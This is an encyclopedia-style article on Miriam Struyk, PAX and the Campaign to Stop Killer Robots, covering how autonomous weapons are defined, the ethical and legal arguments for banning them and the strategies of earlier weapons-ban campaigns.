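# Miriam Struyk and PAX's campaign against autonomous weapons

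## Miriam Struyk, PAX and the founding of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Miriam Struyk is a Dutch peace campaigner who built up the disarmament work of PAX, the largest peace organisation in the Netherlands, and later became its director of programmes. In 2013 she helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants an international treaty against weapons that pick out and attack targets without meaningful human control. The campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", while diplomats tend to say "lethal autonomous weapon systems". PAX uses both terms.

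Several organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Struyk wrote only a small part of what PAX has published on autonomous weapons. For almost any claim about the campaign, it therefore matters whether the source is Struyk, a colleague at PAX or another member of the coalition.

### Struyk's career and her employer

According to PAX's notice of her appointment as director of programmes, Struyk started in 1996, in the wake of the war in the former Yugoslavia, and was stationed in the Balkans. No organisation was called PAX at the time, although the notice uses that name for her employer. There were instead two peace movements with church roots. Pax Christi Netherlands, the Dutch part of a Catholic movement, dated from 1948. The Dutch churches and Pax Christi had founded the Interchurch Peace Council (IKV, its Dutch initials) in 1966 to promote political solutions to wars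 and crises; PAX associates it with the Protestant churches. According to PAX's report on 2017, the two movements set up a joint organisation in 2006 to carry out their work. It was called IKV Pax Christi until 2014, when it became PAX, so Struyk's articles on killer robots from 2013 and early 2014 carry the older name.

After the Balkans she ran the organisation's lobbying, and her interests widened to the southern Caucasus. Then, about ten years before her promotion, she created a department for humanitarian disarmament, the effort to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people rather than to keep rival armies in balance. Her specialists led international coalitions on armed drones, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. She had a leading role in the campaign that led to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned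 with risks from technology, interviewed her for a podcast in 2017 and also credited her with developing global campaigns against investment in the makers of cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

Struyk most likely became acting director in the spring of 2017. PAX's notice of her promotion is undated, but it describes her as partly filling the place of Freek Landmeter, the operations director, who had left by 1 May 2017. The board decided that April to appoint an acting director for programmes and fundraising, and the podcast, recorded less than two weeks before the UN adopted its nuclear ban treaty on 7 July 2017, already introduces her as programmes director. The notice most likely came out later that year or in 2018, since it mentions a third director still to be named, and PAX settled on a board of three, to start in 2018, in the months after April. A 2014 article calls her "program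 director", but Landmeter was still in his post then, so the phrase probably means that she directed the disarmament programme.

She kept the post for some years. PAX listed her in the three-person management that took office on 1 January 2020, with Anna Timmerman as general director and Radboud van Delft responsible for the organisation, and its report on 2019 lists the same three people. She had left the board by 2024, for which PAX's *Annual report 2024* (2026) lists only two directors, Rolien Sasse and Martje van Nes. After Van Nes left that spring, the supervisory board reduced the number of directors to one, with a head of programmes below director level. Struyk's current post is unclear. Daan Kayser leads PAX's project on autonomous weapons.

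PAX is a mid-sized organisation, with 150 staff at the end of 2017 and about 130 at the start of 2020. It has its headquarters in Utrecht and staff in Brussels and New York who lobby the European Union and the United Nations. Most of its work is unrelated to autonomous weapons. For example, it supports local peace talks in South Sudan and trained Iraqi security forces in protecting civilians. Its income in 2024 was €17.8 million. The Dutch foreign ministry was its largest institutional donor, but PAX still took the Dutch state to court over parts for Israeli fighter jets. Large subsidies then ran out, and PAX expected to work from January 2026 with less than half its previous resources. Its strategy still includes military use of AI among the dangers of new technology. But a treaty campaign of this kind needs a few specialists who attend meetings in Geneva for ten years or more, and PAX will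 find it harder to pay for them on a smaller budget.

### What counts as a killer robot

*Killer Robots*, PAX's current web page on the subject, describes an autonomous weapon as one that finds and attacks a target based on sensor data, without a person approving the particular attack. A person switches the weapon on, but does not know exactly where or when it will strike during the period that follows. This description is broader than the one the campaigners started with.

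Struyk told the Future of Life Institute that autonomy is a continuum and that her concern is with what the field calls the critical functions, selecting a target and attacking it. The campaign does not object to machines doing many other things by themselves. For example, the X-47B, an American drone that was in testing when the campaign began, could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it unaided. Campaigners disliked where that design was heading, but they were not asking for human control of landing.

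How far a person takes part in those two functions is usually described by a "loop", meaning the chain of steps from spotting something to firing at it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a report of November 2012 written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorts robotic weapons this way:

| Position of the human | What the weapon does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects targets and fires only on command | Decides on each attack |
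| On the loop | Selects targets and fires by itself | Watches and can override |
| Out of the loop | Selects targets and fires by itself | Nothing |

The remotely piloted drones of that time belong in the first row. Human Rights Watch applied the term "fully autonomous weapon" to the last row and to any weapon in the middle row whose human supervision is so limited that the weapon effectively operates without it. Classifying a middle-row weapon therefore requires judgement.

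Ship defence guns are hard to classify. The American Phalanx, first installed on a ship in 1980, detects an incoming missile or aircraft, tracks it and fires 20-millimetre rounds at a rate of 3,000 or more a minute. The Dutch navy has used a comparable gun since the 1980s, the Goalkeeper, designed by Thales Nederland and sold to the navies of at least seven other countries. Both guns select and attack targets. Yet Struyk and Ekelhof (2013), in *Robotisering van het leger een reëel gevaar* ("Robotisation of the army a real danger"), an article for a Dutch foreign affairs journal, called the Goalkeeper automatic rather than a killer robot, because it does one bounded task in a bounded space, follows a fixed algorithm and still allows a person to step in. Merel Ekelhof was then a law student and an intern at IKV Pax Christi.

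They drew on a distinction that Human Rights Watch had taken from the British roboticist Noel Sharkey. An automatic robot runs through a programmed sequence in a structured setting, like an arm painting cars in a factory. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in open, unstructured surroundings and adjusts to what it senses there. The sky around a warship under missile attack is more structured than a street, and so closer to the factory.

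The distinction makes some sense, but it does not fully meet the campaigners' needs because it depends on the weapon's surroundings and hardly at all on the operator. Struyk and Ekelhof themselves wrote that such systems involved almost no human input, and that operators of some weapons had a few seconds to veto. Human Rights Watch cited the military analyst Peter W. Singer on a land version of the Phalanx, whose operators have half a second to veto and seldom challenge the machine. It also pointed to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. Human Rights Watch was partly reassured that these guns are stationary, defensive, and used against munitions.

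The South Korean SGR-1, a stationary sentry robot on the border with North Korea, is a harder case because its targets are people. Struyk and Ekelhof listed it with the automatic systems, since the demilitarised zone is a closed area. The robot normally needed a human command to fire, but Human Rights Watch put it in a separate and more worrying group because it was built for use against people and reportedly had a mode in which it could fire without that command. Human Rights Watch's classification seems better, because closing off an area does not help a sensor detect whether someone is surrendering.

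Perhaps for this reason the campaign came to rely less on the word "autonomous" and more on the phrase "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British NGO that works against harm from particular weapons, coined the phrase to mean that people must keep real control over when, where and against whom force is used. In their 2013 article, Struyk and Ekelhof wrote that this would require the operator to have enough information to form an adequate picture of the target area and of what an attack would do there. Pressing a button when a light comes on would not be enough, nor would programming an area of operation beforehand and leaving the rest to the machine.

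This standard can justify a ship's gun on better grounds than that it is "automatic". Moyes, who took part in the same podcast as Struyk, said that missile defences on ships may have substantial autonomy, but only while a person has them activated and within a clearly defined space, so that people can still exert control. Neither of them offered a finished definition of meaningful human control. Moyes thought this openness was useful at that stage because it left governments room to talk. Struyk proposed that a government that sees no problem should look at the systems it already has, explain why control over them is still meaningful, and then say where it would draw the line. That is a sensible way to open a discussion, but until somebody settles what the phrase requires, a government can endorse it and still buy whatever weapons it likes.

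PAX's current wording treats the ship guns differently again. A Goalkeeper that somebody has switched on fits the broad description of an autonomous weapon. PAX now wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for the others, so the gun can fit the definition without being banned.

### From a report on drones to a coalition

IKV Pax Christi first wrote about autonomous weapons in May 2011, in the report *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?* Cor Oudes and Wim Zwijnenburg wrote it, though disarmament was Struyk's department. It mainly explored the debate on drones, with fully autonomous weapons as the next step to worry about. The Rathenau Institute, a Dutch organization that studies technology and society, published a book in 2012 arguing that the government should seek an international ban on autonomous armed robots.

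In *Killer Robots*, a 2014 article for a Catalan peace institute, Struyk and Ekelhof wrote that NGOs met in New York in October 2011 and decided to start an international campaign together. The year appears to be a mistake. The Campaign's own history dates the founding meeting to October 2012, which also fits better with its launch six months later.

*Losing Humanity* appeared in November 2012, the month after that meeting, and Struyk and Ekelhof credited it with fuelling the worldwide discussion. It argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war, and it called on all states to prohibit their development, production and use by treaty. Such weapons did not yet exist, but some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. The same month, the US Department of Defense published a policy on autonomy in weapons that called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over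 the use of force". Struyk and Ekelhof read this as leaving open the possibility of autonomous weapons later.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots went public in London in April 2013. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, told a briefing in parliament that autonomous weapons would cross a moral line. Sharkey also spoke about the technology at a parliamentary briefing that month. He argued that robots might be able to distinguish a tank from a school bus in twenty years, but that war requires them to distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

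A steering committee ran the coalition. Its early members included Human Rights Watch, as coordinator, IKV Pax Christi, Article 36, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (the scientists' group that Sharkey had co-founded), Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan, the Pugwash Conferences and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Several of them had worked on the landmine or cluster munition bans. Struyk was a member of the board, according to the author note in her 2013 article, and the 2014 article introduces her as a co-founder. That title is fair if it is taken to mean that she was one of several founders. The Future of Life Institute also credited Moyes with helping to found the campaign, and by PAX's own account, it joined forces with a group of other NGOs.

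Unlike the others, PAX could press the Dutch government, and much of the 2013 article is about this. The Netherlands had no policy on autonomous weapons at the time. In 2012, Defence Minister Hans Hillen had said that robots would never take over the soldier's task. His successor, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, confirmed that two Dutch research institutes were studying autonomous systems on their own initiative, while the armed forces used only unarmed, remotely piloted vehicles. In July 2013, an official committee on international law conceded that armed drones might one day operate autonomously, but left them out of its advice. Struyk and Ekelhof asked for a policy soon. They quoted Foreign Minister Frans Timmermans, who had remarked that in military history the rules trail behind the weapons, and replied that this could still be avoided with killer robots.

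In early 2014 the two also prepared a longer paper setting out eight objections to killer robots. By then 44 countries had spoken publicly on the subject, all since the end of May 2013, and UN talks were about to begin in Geneva. PAX now says the coalition has more than 200 NGOs in over 60 countries.

On earlier campaigns, Struyk had drawn her motivation from visiting places where a weapon had been used, seeing what it did and working with survivors. In 2017, she told the Future of Life Institute that killer robots were harder to campaign against because, depending on the definition, they were not yet in use on the battlefield. She campaigned against them anyway because she thought the stakes were high enough.

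## The arguments for banning autonomous weapons before they are used

Ekelhof and Struyk (2014) published *Deadly Decisions*, the longer paper they had been preparing, shortly before the first UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014. They set out eight objections to fully autonomous weapons and asked for a ban on developing, producing and using them, with a moratorium until states had negotiated a treaty. They drew mostly on philosophers, roboticists and military writers and did little research of their own. Some of their objections would weaken if machines became good enough, but others would still hold or even grow stronger.

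| Objection | Claim | Would better machines weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Killing without a heart | A machine should not decide to kill a person | No |
| Lowering the threshold | Leaders start wars more easily when their own soldiers run no risk | No |
| Distinction | Machines cannot tell combatants from civilians | Yes |
| Proportionality | Machines cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain | Yes |
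| Accountability gap | Nobody answers for an unlawful killing | In part |
| Lack of transparency | Governments can build and use the weapons in secret | No |
| Unanticipated consequences | Fear and hatred lead to retaliation and more conflict | In part |
| Proliferation | The weapons spread to other states and armed groups | No |

### The objection of principle

Struyk put ethics above the other arguments on this list. On 15 May 2014 she spoke in Geneva at a side event during the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that covers weapons of this sort. She believed killer robots would never be able to comply with the law of war, but said nobody should develop them even if they could (Struyk, 2014, *Side event Killer Robots at CCW*).

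She argued that people are moral agents who can reflect and, as Kant put it, set ends for themselves. She also argued that the law is only a minimum, and that a good soldier sometimes does less than it permits. She thought it demeaning for everyone to live knowing that a machine's calculation might count them as collateral damage. *Deadly Decisions* adds that emotions such as compassion and an instinctive reluctance to kill restrain soldiers, and that some desert when a regime orders them to fire on civilians, as happened in Syria.

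Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who works on such systems, sees soldiers' emotions as a reason to use robots instead. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who co-founded the same scientists' group as Sharkey, summarises Arkin's argument that a robot feels no fear or anger, can accept more danger to itself before it fires, and may have better sensors and combine information faster. Arkin also pointed to the attitudes and conduct of American soldiers in Iraq, and Sparrow found this part persuasive. Ekelhof and Struyk replied that a commander can still send out a robot in anger. Their example of the deserters is stronger, because a ruler with obedient machines depends less on people who might refuse. But that is an argument about tyranny and does not show that killing by machine is wrong in itself.

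Sparrow asked what could make using autonomous weapons wrong, starting from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, anything we intentionally do to someone must address them as a person. Someone who distinguishes a combatant from a civilian, and spares the civilian, acknowledges the humanity of both. When an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody has made that decision about the person it kills.

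Sparrow then raised a difficulty for his own argument. It works best if the robot itself does the killing, but a robot that is not a moral agent looks more like a tool its commander uses to kill. If it is a tool, whether its use shows disrespect depends largely on convention, as it does with the treatment of the dead. He concluded that the case for calling these weapons "evil in themselves" is weaker than some critics had claimed, but still strong enough to justify a prohibition.

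This seems about right, but it makes the objection less useful against a government that does not share the convention. The objection also applies far more to people than to equipment, because equipment such as a missile cannot be wronged. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the same distinction. According to a paper of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons that target people unethical and wants them banned.

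### Public revulsion and the Martens Clause

Ekelhof and Struyk also appealed to public opinion. They wrote that audiences at PAX's talks usually reacted to autonomous weapons with disbelief or horror, and that nobody had ever found the idea attractive. They connected this to the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war under which states must judge a weapon by the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience" even when no specific treaty covers it. They concluded that using a weapon that citizens strongly disapprove of should count as a violation of international law. However, lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself, and it contains no method for determining what the public conscience dictates.

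People who come to a peace organisation's talks are a poor sample, so the better evidence was a survey by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts. In May 2013 she surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. Of these, 55% opposed fully autonomous weapons (39% strongly), 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure. When asked about the new campaign for a ban, 53% supported it. Opposition of 55% is far from the universal horror that Ekelhof and Struyk described. They gave none of these figures, reporting only that a majority was opposed and that disapproval was highest among respondents with a military background.

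Carpenter's respondents were also judging the weapon without any particular situation in mind. Michael Horowitz, another American political scientist, described specific situations to people in a survey experiment, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Support rose significantly when he told them that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons, and they were much more willing to use the weapons if that would protect American troops. People outside the United States dislike the weapons too, and an Ipsos poll for the campaign in 2018 found 61% opposed across 26 countries. But Horowitz's results suggest that many people would set aside their dislike for the sake of safety, while Struyk's ethical objection applies even if the weapons would make people safer.

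### Distinction and proportionality

The passages on machine vision are now the most outdated. On the principle of distinction, Ekelhof and Struyk relied on Sharkey, who said in April 2013 that vision systems could just about tell a human from a car, but not from a statue or a dog on its hind legs. In their Dutch article that year, Struyk and Ekelhof added a dancing bear to these examples. Sharkey had written in 2012 that machines might achieve some limited visual discrimination within fifty years, in narrowly constrained circumstances.

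Ordinary AI models can now recognise a dog, a statue or a bear in a photograph, and describe what the people in a street scene are doing and carrying. Programs small enough to run on a drone can follow people and vehicles in live video. Arkin's guess in 2009 that machines might discriminate as well as humans within twenty years looks much more plausible now than when Ekelhof and Struyk put it in a footnote.

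Distinction requires more than recognising a person, however. Sparrow pointed out that in many places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, so a rifle does not make someone a combatant. An unconscious, wounded soldier is not a lawful target but may look just like one lying in ambush. A warship with a hole below the waterline, whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat, may have the same radar profile as one that is ready to fight. Sparrow thought in 2016 that a computer would need something like human-level general intelligence to judge such cases. AI has advanced so much since then that Struyk's "never" is probably wrong. But success with photographs is weak evidence that a weapon could make these judgements through smoke, from a bad angle, on whatever processor it can carry and against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

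Sparrow also thought critics had overlooked settings where targets are easier to identify. Submarines, combat aircraft, air defences and tanks have distinctive shapes or signatures, and some of them fight where there are few civilians. Existing systems could already identify military equipment reliably in such settings, so he considered the claim that machines would never do this false. Recognising surrender remained difficult even there. The principle of distinction therefore supports limits on where armies use autonomous weapons and which targets they attack, but not the total ban Ekelhof and Struyk wanted.

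Proportionality forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. Ekelhof and Struyk argued that nobody can reduce this to a formula, such as three dead children for one low-level terrorist. Judges ask what a reasonable person would have done, and a programmer cannot foresee every situation on a battlefield. The point about programmers is weaker now that AI systems learn from examples and need no rule for each case. A harder problem is that a target's value depends on the state of the whole campaign, about which the weapon may have very little information.

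The philosopher Vincent Müller proposed in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016) that the commander make this judgement beforehand. A commander with good reason to believe that only enemy warships occupy a stretch of ocean could release a weapon to attack whatever it finds there. Müller considers it an empirical question whether robots can meet the two legal tests, and the law already forbids using any weapon that fails them. His proposal suits the open sea better than a town, where civilians move about after the commander has decided. It also puts a person back in control of when and where force is used, which is much of what the campaign asks for.

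### Who answers for a wrongful killing

In 2007, Sparrow gave the example of an autonomous weapon that bombs a column of soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. Ekelhof and Struyk followed his reasoning closely when they considered who could be held responsible for such an attack.

- **The robot.** Nobody can punish a machine in any way that matters to it or would satisfy the victims. Sharkey compared it to threatening to break the door off a washing machine that leaves stains. Blaming the robot would also give the army a convenient excuse.
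- **The programmer.** Teams write millions of lines of code, and no member knows the whole program. Its parts may interact in ways that nobody tested, and it may meet enemy robots whose algorithms are secret.
- **The manufacturer.** Many companies supply the components, and the final assembler cannot predict what the weapon will do. The company may also have warned the buyer about its limits. Sparrow likened blaming the makers to holding parents responsible for children who have left their care.
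- **The commander.** No officer orders the particular attack. The enemy may have jammed or hacked the weapon, and no test covers every circumstance, so the commander lacks sufficient control over it.

They concluded that the result would be a vacuum in which no mechanism of responsibility could work. In Geneva, Struyk said only that such a vacuum may exist, which is easier to defend.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, compare the robot to a child soldier, as Sparrow had, but reach the opposite conclusion, that the commander is responsible for its killings. They argue that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for the killings those children carried out because he gave weapons to people who lacked the competence to use them. In the same way, generals and politicians who deploy a robot that is not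 fit for its task are responsible for what it does.

Thomas Simpson and Müller did accept a smaller gap in responsibility. They compared killer robots to bridges, which engineers build to withstand certain loads and floods. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps a bridge away, people may die without anyone being to blame. For killer robots, public authorities would likewise have to set the required reliability, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions of use. Some civilians would still die through malfunctions for which nobody was to blame. Simpson and Müller would allow this only if the robots put the enemy country's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and if that risk were as low as technology permits.

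To judge whether it is fair to remove all risk from one's own soldiers and leave some with foreign civilians, they compared policies for protecting 20 million people. Each person had a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 deaths were likely.

| Policy | Risk after the policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
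| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than Policy E but is objectionable because it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the sake of the rest. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Killer robots would resemble Policy G if they did lower the risk to civilians.

This answers the claim that responsibility must disappear. It is less clear that it justifies the weapons, because the comparison assumes the amount of fighting stays the same. If robots halved the risk to civilians in each operation and governments then launched three times as many operations, the total risk would rise by half. Sparrow also rejects using the average human soldier as the standard for killing innocent people. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because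 others kill three. If villagers say they would rather face robots than badly trained soldiers, he regards that consent as coerced, because an army is threatening them either way.

The practical worry remains that officials will blame the machine regardless of the law. In December 2013 an American drone strike in Yemen killed at least 13 people on their way to a wedding. People were operating the drone, but a military official said that it had mistaken the wedding party for an al-Qaeda convoy.

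Struyk has never accepted the argument that autonomous weapons might spare civilians. In 2013 she and Ekelhof called the idea that they would make wars less bloody completely wrong, although they had no data to support this. When the Future of Life Institute put the argument to her in 2017, she replied that earlier weapons had not been as precise as their makers promised. She also considered the debate unfair, because the argument came mainly from states with advanced industries, which would probably be the first to use the weapons. She suggested that moral arguments suddenly matter when people imagine the weapons being used against their own soldiers or in their own country.

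That is a good test of whether a government means what it says. It does not settle the factual question, since a civilian who expects to be attacked anyway might sensibly prefer the more accurate weapon. Moyes gave the more useful answer in the same conversation when he said that those who use weapons and defend them as acceptable have generally not taken the lead in collecting open data on whom they killed and injured. Without such data, nobody can check whether Simpson and Müller's condition holds.

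### Easier wars, secrecy and spread

If autonomous weapons worked perfectly, they might make war more tempting. In their article for the Catalan institute, Struyk and Ekelhof wrote that body bags play a vital role because they can lose politicians votes. *Deadly Decisions* extends this to returning soldiers, whose injuries and stories make a distant war real to people at home. Without them, the public becomes a passive observer, parliament has less reason to object, and a war that kills few of the country's own people can go on for longer.

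Sparrow agrees that robotic weapons make war more likely, but he notes that remotely piloted drones and other means of fighting from a distance do too. Müller doubts that autonomous weapons would add much to the effect drones already have. The objection is therefore plausible, but it also applies to weapons the campaign does not want to ban.

Ekelhof and Struyk also warned of fear and hatred, citing a 2012 report from Stanford and New York University on the anxiety and trauma of people living under American drones in Pakistan. They also cited a journalist's account of how al-Qaeda in Yemen had grown from 200 or 300 members to more than 1,000 since drone attacks began there in 2009. They argued that an enemy who cannot reach the soldiers may attack civilians in the country that sent the robots. All of this evidence comes from drones with human pilots, so any claim that autonomous weapons would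 provoke worse reactions is a guess.

They had a more specific example about secrecy. The law of war requires states to review new weapons but not to publish the reviews, and few states had a review procedure. American military lawyers had approved the Predator drone for surveillance and the Hellfire missile separately, then decided that the combination needed no new review. An autonomous weapon could escape review in the same way, because software for finding targets is not a weapon until somebody arms the machine that carries it. A robot could also record an attack more completely than a soldier could remember it, but the government that owns the robot would decide who sees the record.

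Ekelhof and Struyk argued that autonomous weapons would proliferate because they would be cheap and easy to copy. Sharkey had suggested a price as low as £250. They conceded that armed groups would probably manage only crude versions, such as a sentry gun that fires at anyone who comes near. Their example of a Hezbollah drone hitting an Israeli ship in 2006 came from early news reports that were mistaken, as the ship was hit by a missile. Their general point has held up well, because the cameras, processors and software needed for such weapons are now ordinary commercial goods.

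Those goods also underlie the main practical argument against a ban. Struyk heard it in The Hague on 30 November 2017, in a debate with Frans Osinga, an air commodore and professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, and Leon Kester, who studied AI in autonomous systems at the Dutch research organisation TNO. According to Militaire Spectator's *Autonome wapens* (2017), Osinga said a ban was not an option because autonomous systems were developing so fast in the civilian sector. He expected the technology to take another 20 to 30 years to mature, but he was also uneasy about its destabilising effects and its spread to armed groups. Struyk answered that PAX did not believe the weapons were inevitable, and that faith in technical solutions had not always turned out well.

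A Dutch advisory committee had already rejected a moratorium on similar grounds. It thought it hardly possible to stop the spread of the software and hardware, according to Clingendael (2016), the Dutch institute for international relations. Yet states have banned chemical weapons, even though chemistry is also a civilian science. Simpson and Müller, who would permit killer robots, also reject the claim that someone will build them anyway, citing the wide agreement against landmines. Osinga's argument is stronger as a warning about inspection, because a software update could make a remotely piloted weapon autonomous without changing anything an inspector can see. The AIV and CAVV, the two advisory councils behind the earlier advice, later distinguished partly autonomous weapons from fully autonomous ones and recommended banning the latter.

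### Control before the trigger

Kester assured the audience in The Hague that people would not lose moral control, since they would decide what is right and wrong and how the systems must behave. But he admitted it was hard to design a model for meaningful control. The systems would have to understand what they were doing and be able to cooperate with people, and AI researchers still knew little about how to achieve that.

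By then Ekelhof was studying the subject for the Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs, and she thought people in the debate were looking for control in the wrong place. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog, she describes an F-16 pilot's mission to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Before take-off, other people have approved the target, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended satellite-guided bombs. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and presses the release when the computer indicates, without ever seeing the compound or making a legal assessment.

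It is debatable whether the pilot exercises meaningful human control. Ekelhof preferred to ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its decisions, since many people share that control from the planning stage onwards. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), which drew on her fieldwork and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, she added that autonomous technology could lead to a loss of human control but need not. It might even increase human control by giving people a better picture of the situation. Another contributor to the ICRC's blog (2018) was less hopeful and expected human control to become more elusive as weapons relied more on AI.

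Ekelhof's work corrects the idea that a single person at a trigger decides to attack, but much of the campaign's demand still stands. The F-16 pilot can attack knowing so little because other people have already examined that particular compound. If a weapon finds its own target after launch, those people have not examined that target, unless they have restricted the weapon so tightly that it has almost nothing left to choose. Her work also reveals a gap in the campaign's approach. Software that proposes targets to the planners can displace human judgement long before anyone fires, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover that software.

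## Lessons from earlier weapons bans and the attempt at a treaty

Struyk and Richard Moyes discussed how campaigners win weapons bans in the Future of Life Institute's *Banning Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons with Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk* (2017). Campaigners had already won treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and a treaty against nuclear weapons was days away. Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, had cleared landmines and disposed of unexploded bombs before he helped shape the Convention on Cluster Munitions. He said that weapons "don't prohibit themselves". The three treaties have enough in common to show a general method, though neither speaker set one out.

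### How campaigners get a treaty

The earlier campaigns began by documenting harm. Doctors and mine clearers documented the harm from landmines in countries such as Cambodia, where farmers were still losing legs years after the fighting. For cluster munitions, much of the evidence came from southern Lebanon, where unexploded bomblets from the 2006 war lay in fields and gardens. Nuclear campaigners asked what a single bomb would do to a city. Moyes thought the legal conclusion followed fairly simply, because nobody could contain the effects.

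Struyk described the allies a campaign needs as "building blocks": an international coalition of campaigners, the ICRC, and a couple of governments willing to take the lead. She also wanted active citizens and, for killer robots more than for other weapons, academics and people from business.

Governments that want a ban may have to negotiate it without the main users of the weapon. In 1996, talks under the CCW produced only restrictions on landmines, so Canada invited other states to negotiate a ban elsewhere. The following year, 122 states signed the ban in Ottawa, without the United States, Russia or China. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions after CCW members failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban. States negotiated the nuclear ban treaty at a UN conference that could decide by vote, and 122 of them adopted it on 7 July 2017. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to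 take part, and it voted against.

The nuclear states refused to sign the ban treaty, and Moyes did not expect them to suddenly disarm. He expected the treaty to change the legal and political context in which they defend their arsenals, making it easier to put pressure on them. Struyk thought it would also bring the conversation back to what these weapons do, after decades in which people had treated them as almost mythical symbols.

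Landmines are the best evidence that banning a weapon can stigmatize it enough to limit its use. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it hardly used antipersonnel mines for decades after 1991. Stigma can fade, though, and in 2024 the United States agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. There is much less evidence for nuclear weapons, since no state that has them has joined the treaty banning them.

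### Following the money

Struyk's most concrete example of pressure was financial. It is missing from the edited podcast, but in the Future of Life Institute's full recording she described how PAX went after the makers of cluster munitions:

1. Researchers worked out which companies produced the weapon.
2. They looked for the banks, pension funds and insurers that invested in those companies, and published what they found year after year.
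3. They argued that investing was already illegal in spirit. Article 1(1)(c) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids states to assist anyone in making or using the weapon, and campaigners read "assist" as including finance.
4. Customers and governments put pressure on the investors, and the investors put pressure on the producers.

The advantage of this approach is that it can reach a company whose government has stayed outside the treaty, because that company may still want money from a Dutch pension fund. The legal argument in the third step was open to dispute because the article does not mention investment. Struyk said that several states came to accept the reading. Some also passed laws, and since 2013 Dutch law has forbidden financial firms to invest directly in producers of cluster munitions.

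She claimed "some success". The capital available to producers shrank, and one defence company, which she did not name, said it would stop making cluster munitions because they were getting it into trouble with financial institutions. Several companies did stop around then, including Singapore Technologies Engineering in 2015 and the American firm Textron in 2016, but Textron said this was because orders had fallen and export approvals had become hard to get. Divestment probably helped, but the market was already shrinking for other reasons, including the treaty.

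PAX then applied the method to nuclear weapons in a yearly report, *Don't Bank on the Bomb*. Struyk said that investors had put more than half a trillion dollars into 27 companies between 2013 and 2016. The December 2016 edition gave about $498 billion, so she had rounded up slightly. It also counted 390 investors, and the 319 in the podcast's transcript may be a mishearing. More importantly, the total covers finance for whole companies, including Boeing, and much of that money paid for airliners and other things unrelated to nuclear weapons.

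The nuclear treaty again forbids assistance without mentioning finance. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so there is no assistance clause to interpret. Even identifying the companies involved is difficult, because the parts that make a weapon autonomous are mostly ordinary civilian goods, whereas a cluster bomb has a manufacturer. PAX has tried to get around this by questioning technology companies directly and ranking them.

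### How far the comparison holds

Struyk found it hard to campaign without victims, and the lack of them also weakens the first step of the method. Moyes agreed with her that harm on the ground supplies both the evidence and much of the motivation. Struyk was still "a bit of an optimist". She said nuclear weapons would have been much easier to ban if nobody had ever developed them, and that with killer robots there might still be time.

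That was in 2017. PAX now points to the use of the Kargu, a loitering munition (a weapon that waits over an area and then dives onto a target), in Libya, and to growing autonomy in similar weapons in Ukraine. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by November 2026 activists believed armed drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. A ban would therefore no longer be entirely pre-emptive, but this does not mean campaigners have the kind of evidence they had for landmines. It is clear when a mine has injured someone, whereas the wreckage from a drone strike may not show whether a person or a program chose the target, and the army that knows has little reason to tell anyone.

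Moyes used the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting early. In 1995 the states in the CCW agreed on a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, at a time when armies seemed about to bring them to the battlefield. The protocol shows that states can ban a weapon before it has injured many people. But they reached consensus because the major powers did not want the weapon badly enough to fight for it. The United States dropped its opposition shortly before the agreement. Autonomous weapons look far more useful to the states that are building them, so the precedent is weakest as evidence that those states would accept a ban, which is what the campaign needs.

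Struyk said her campaign was less about a weapon system than about keeping a human in control of who counts as a target. That makes it a campaign against a function. Parties to the landmine treaty could count their mines and destroyed tens of millions of them, but nobody can count and destroy autonomy. The 1995 laser protocol is a closer precedent because it lets armies keep their laser rangefinders and forbids only weapons designed to blind. However, designers have to build a blinding laser for that purpose, and inspectors can see the result, which they cannot do with a software update.

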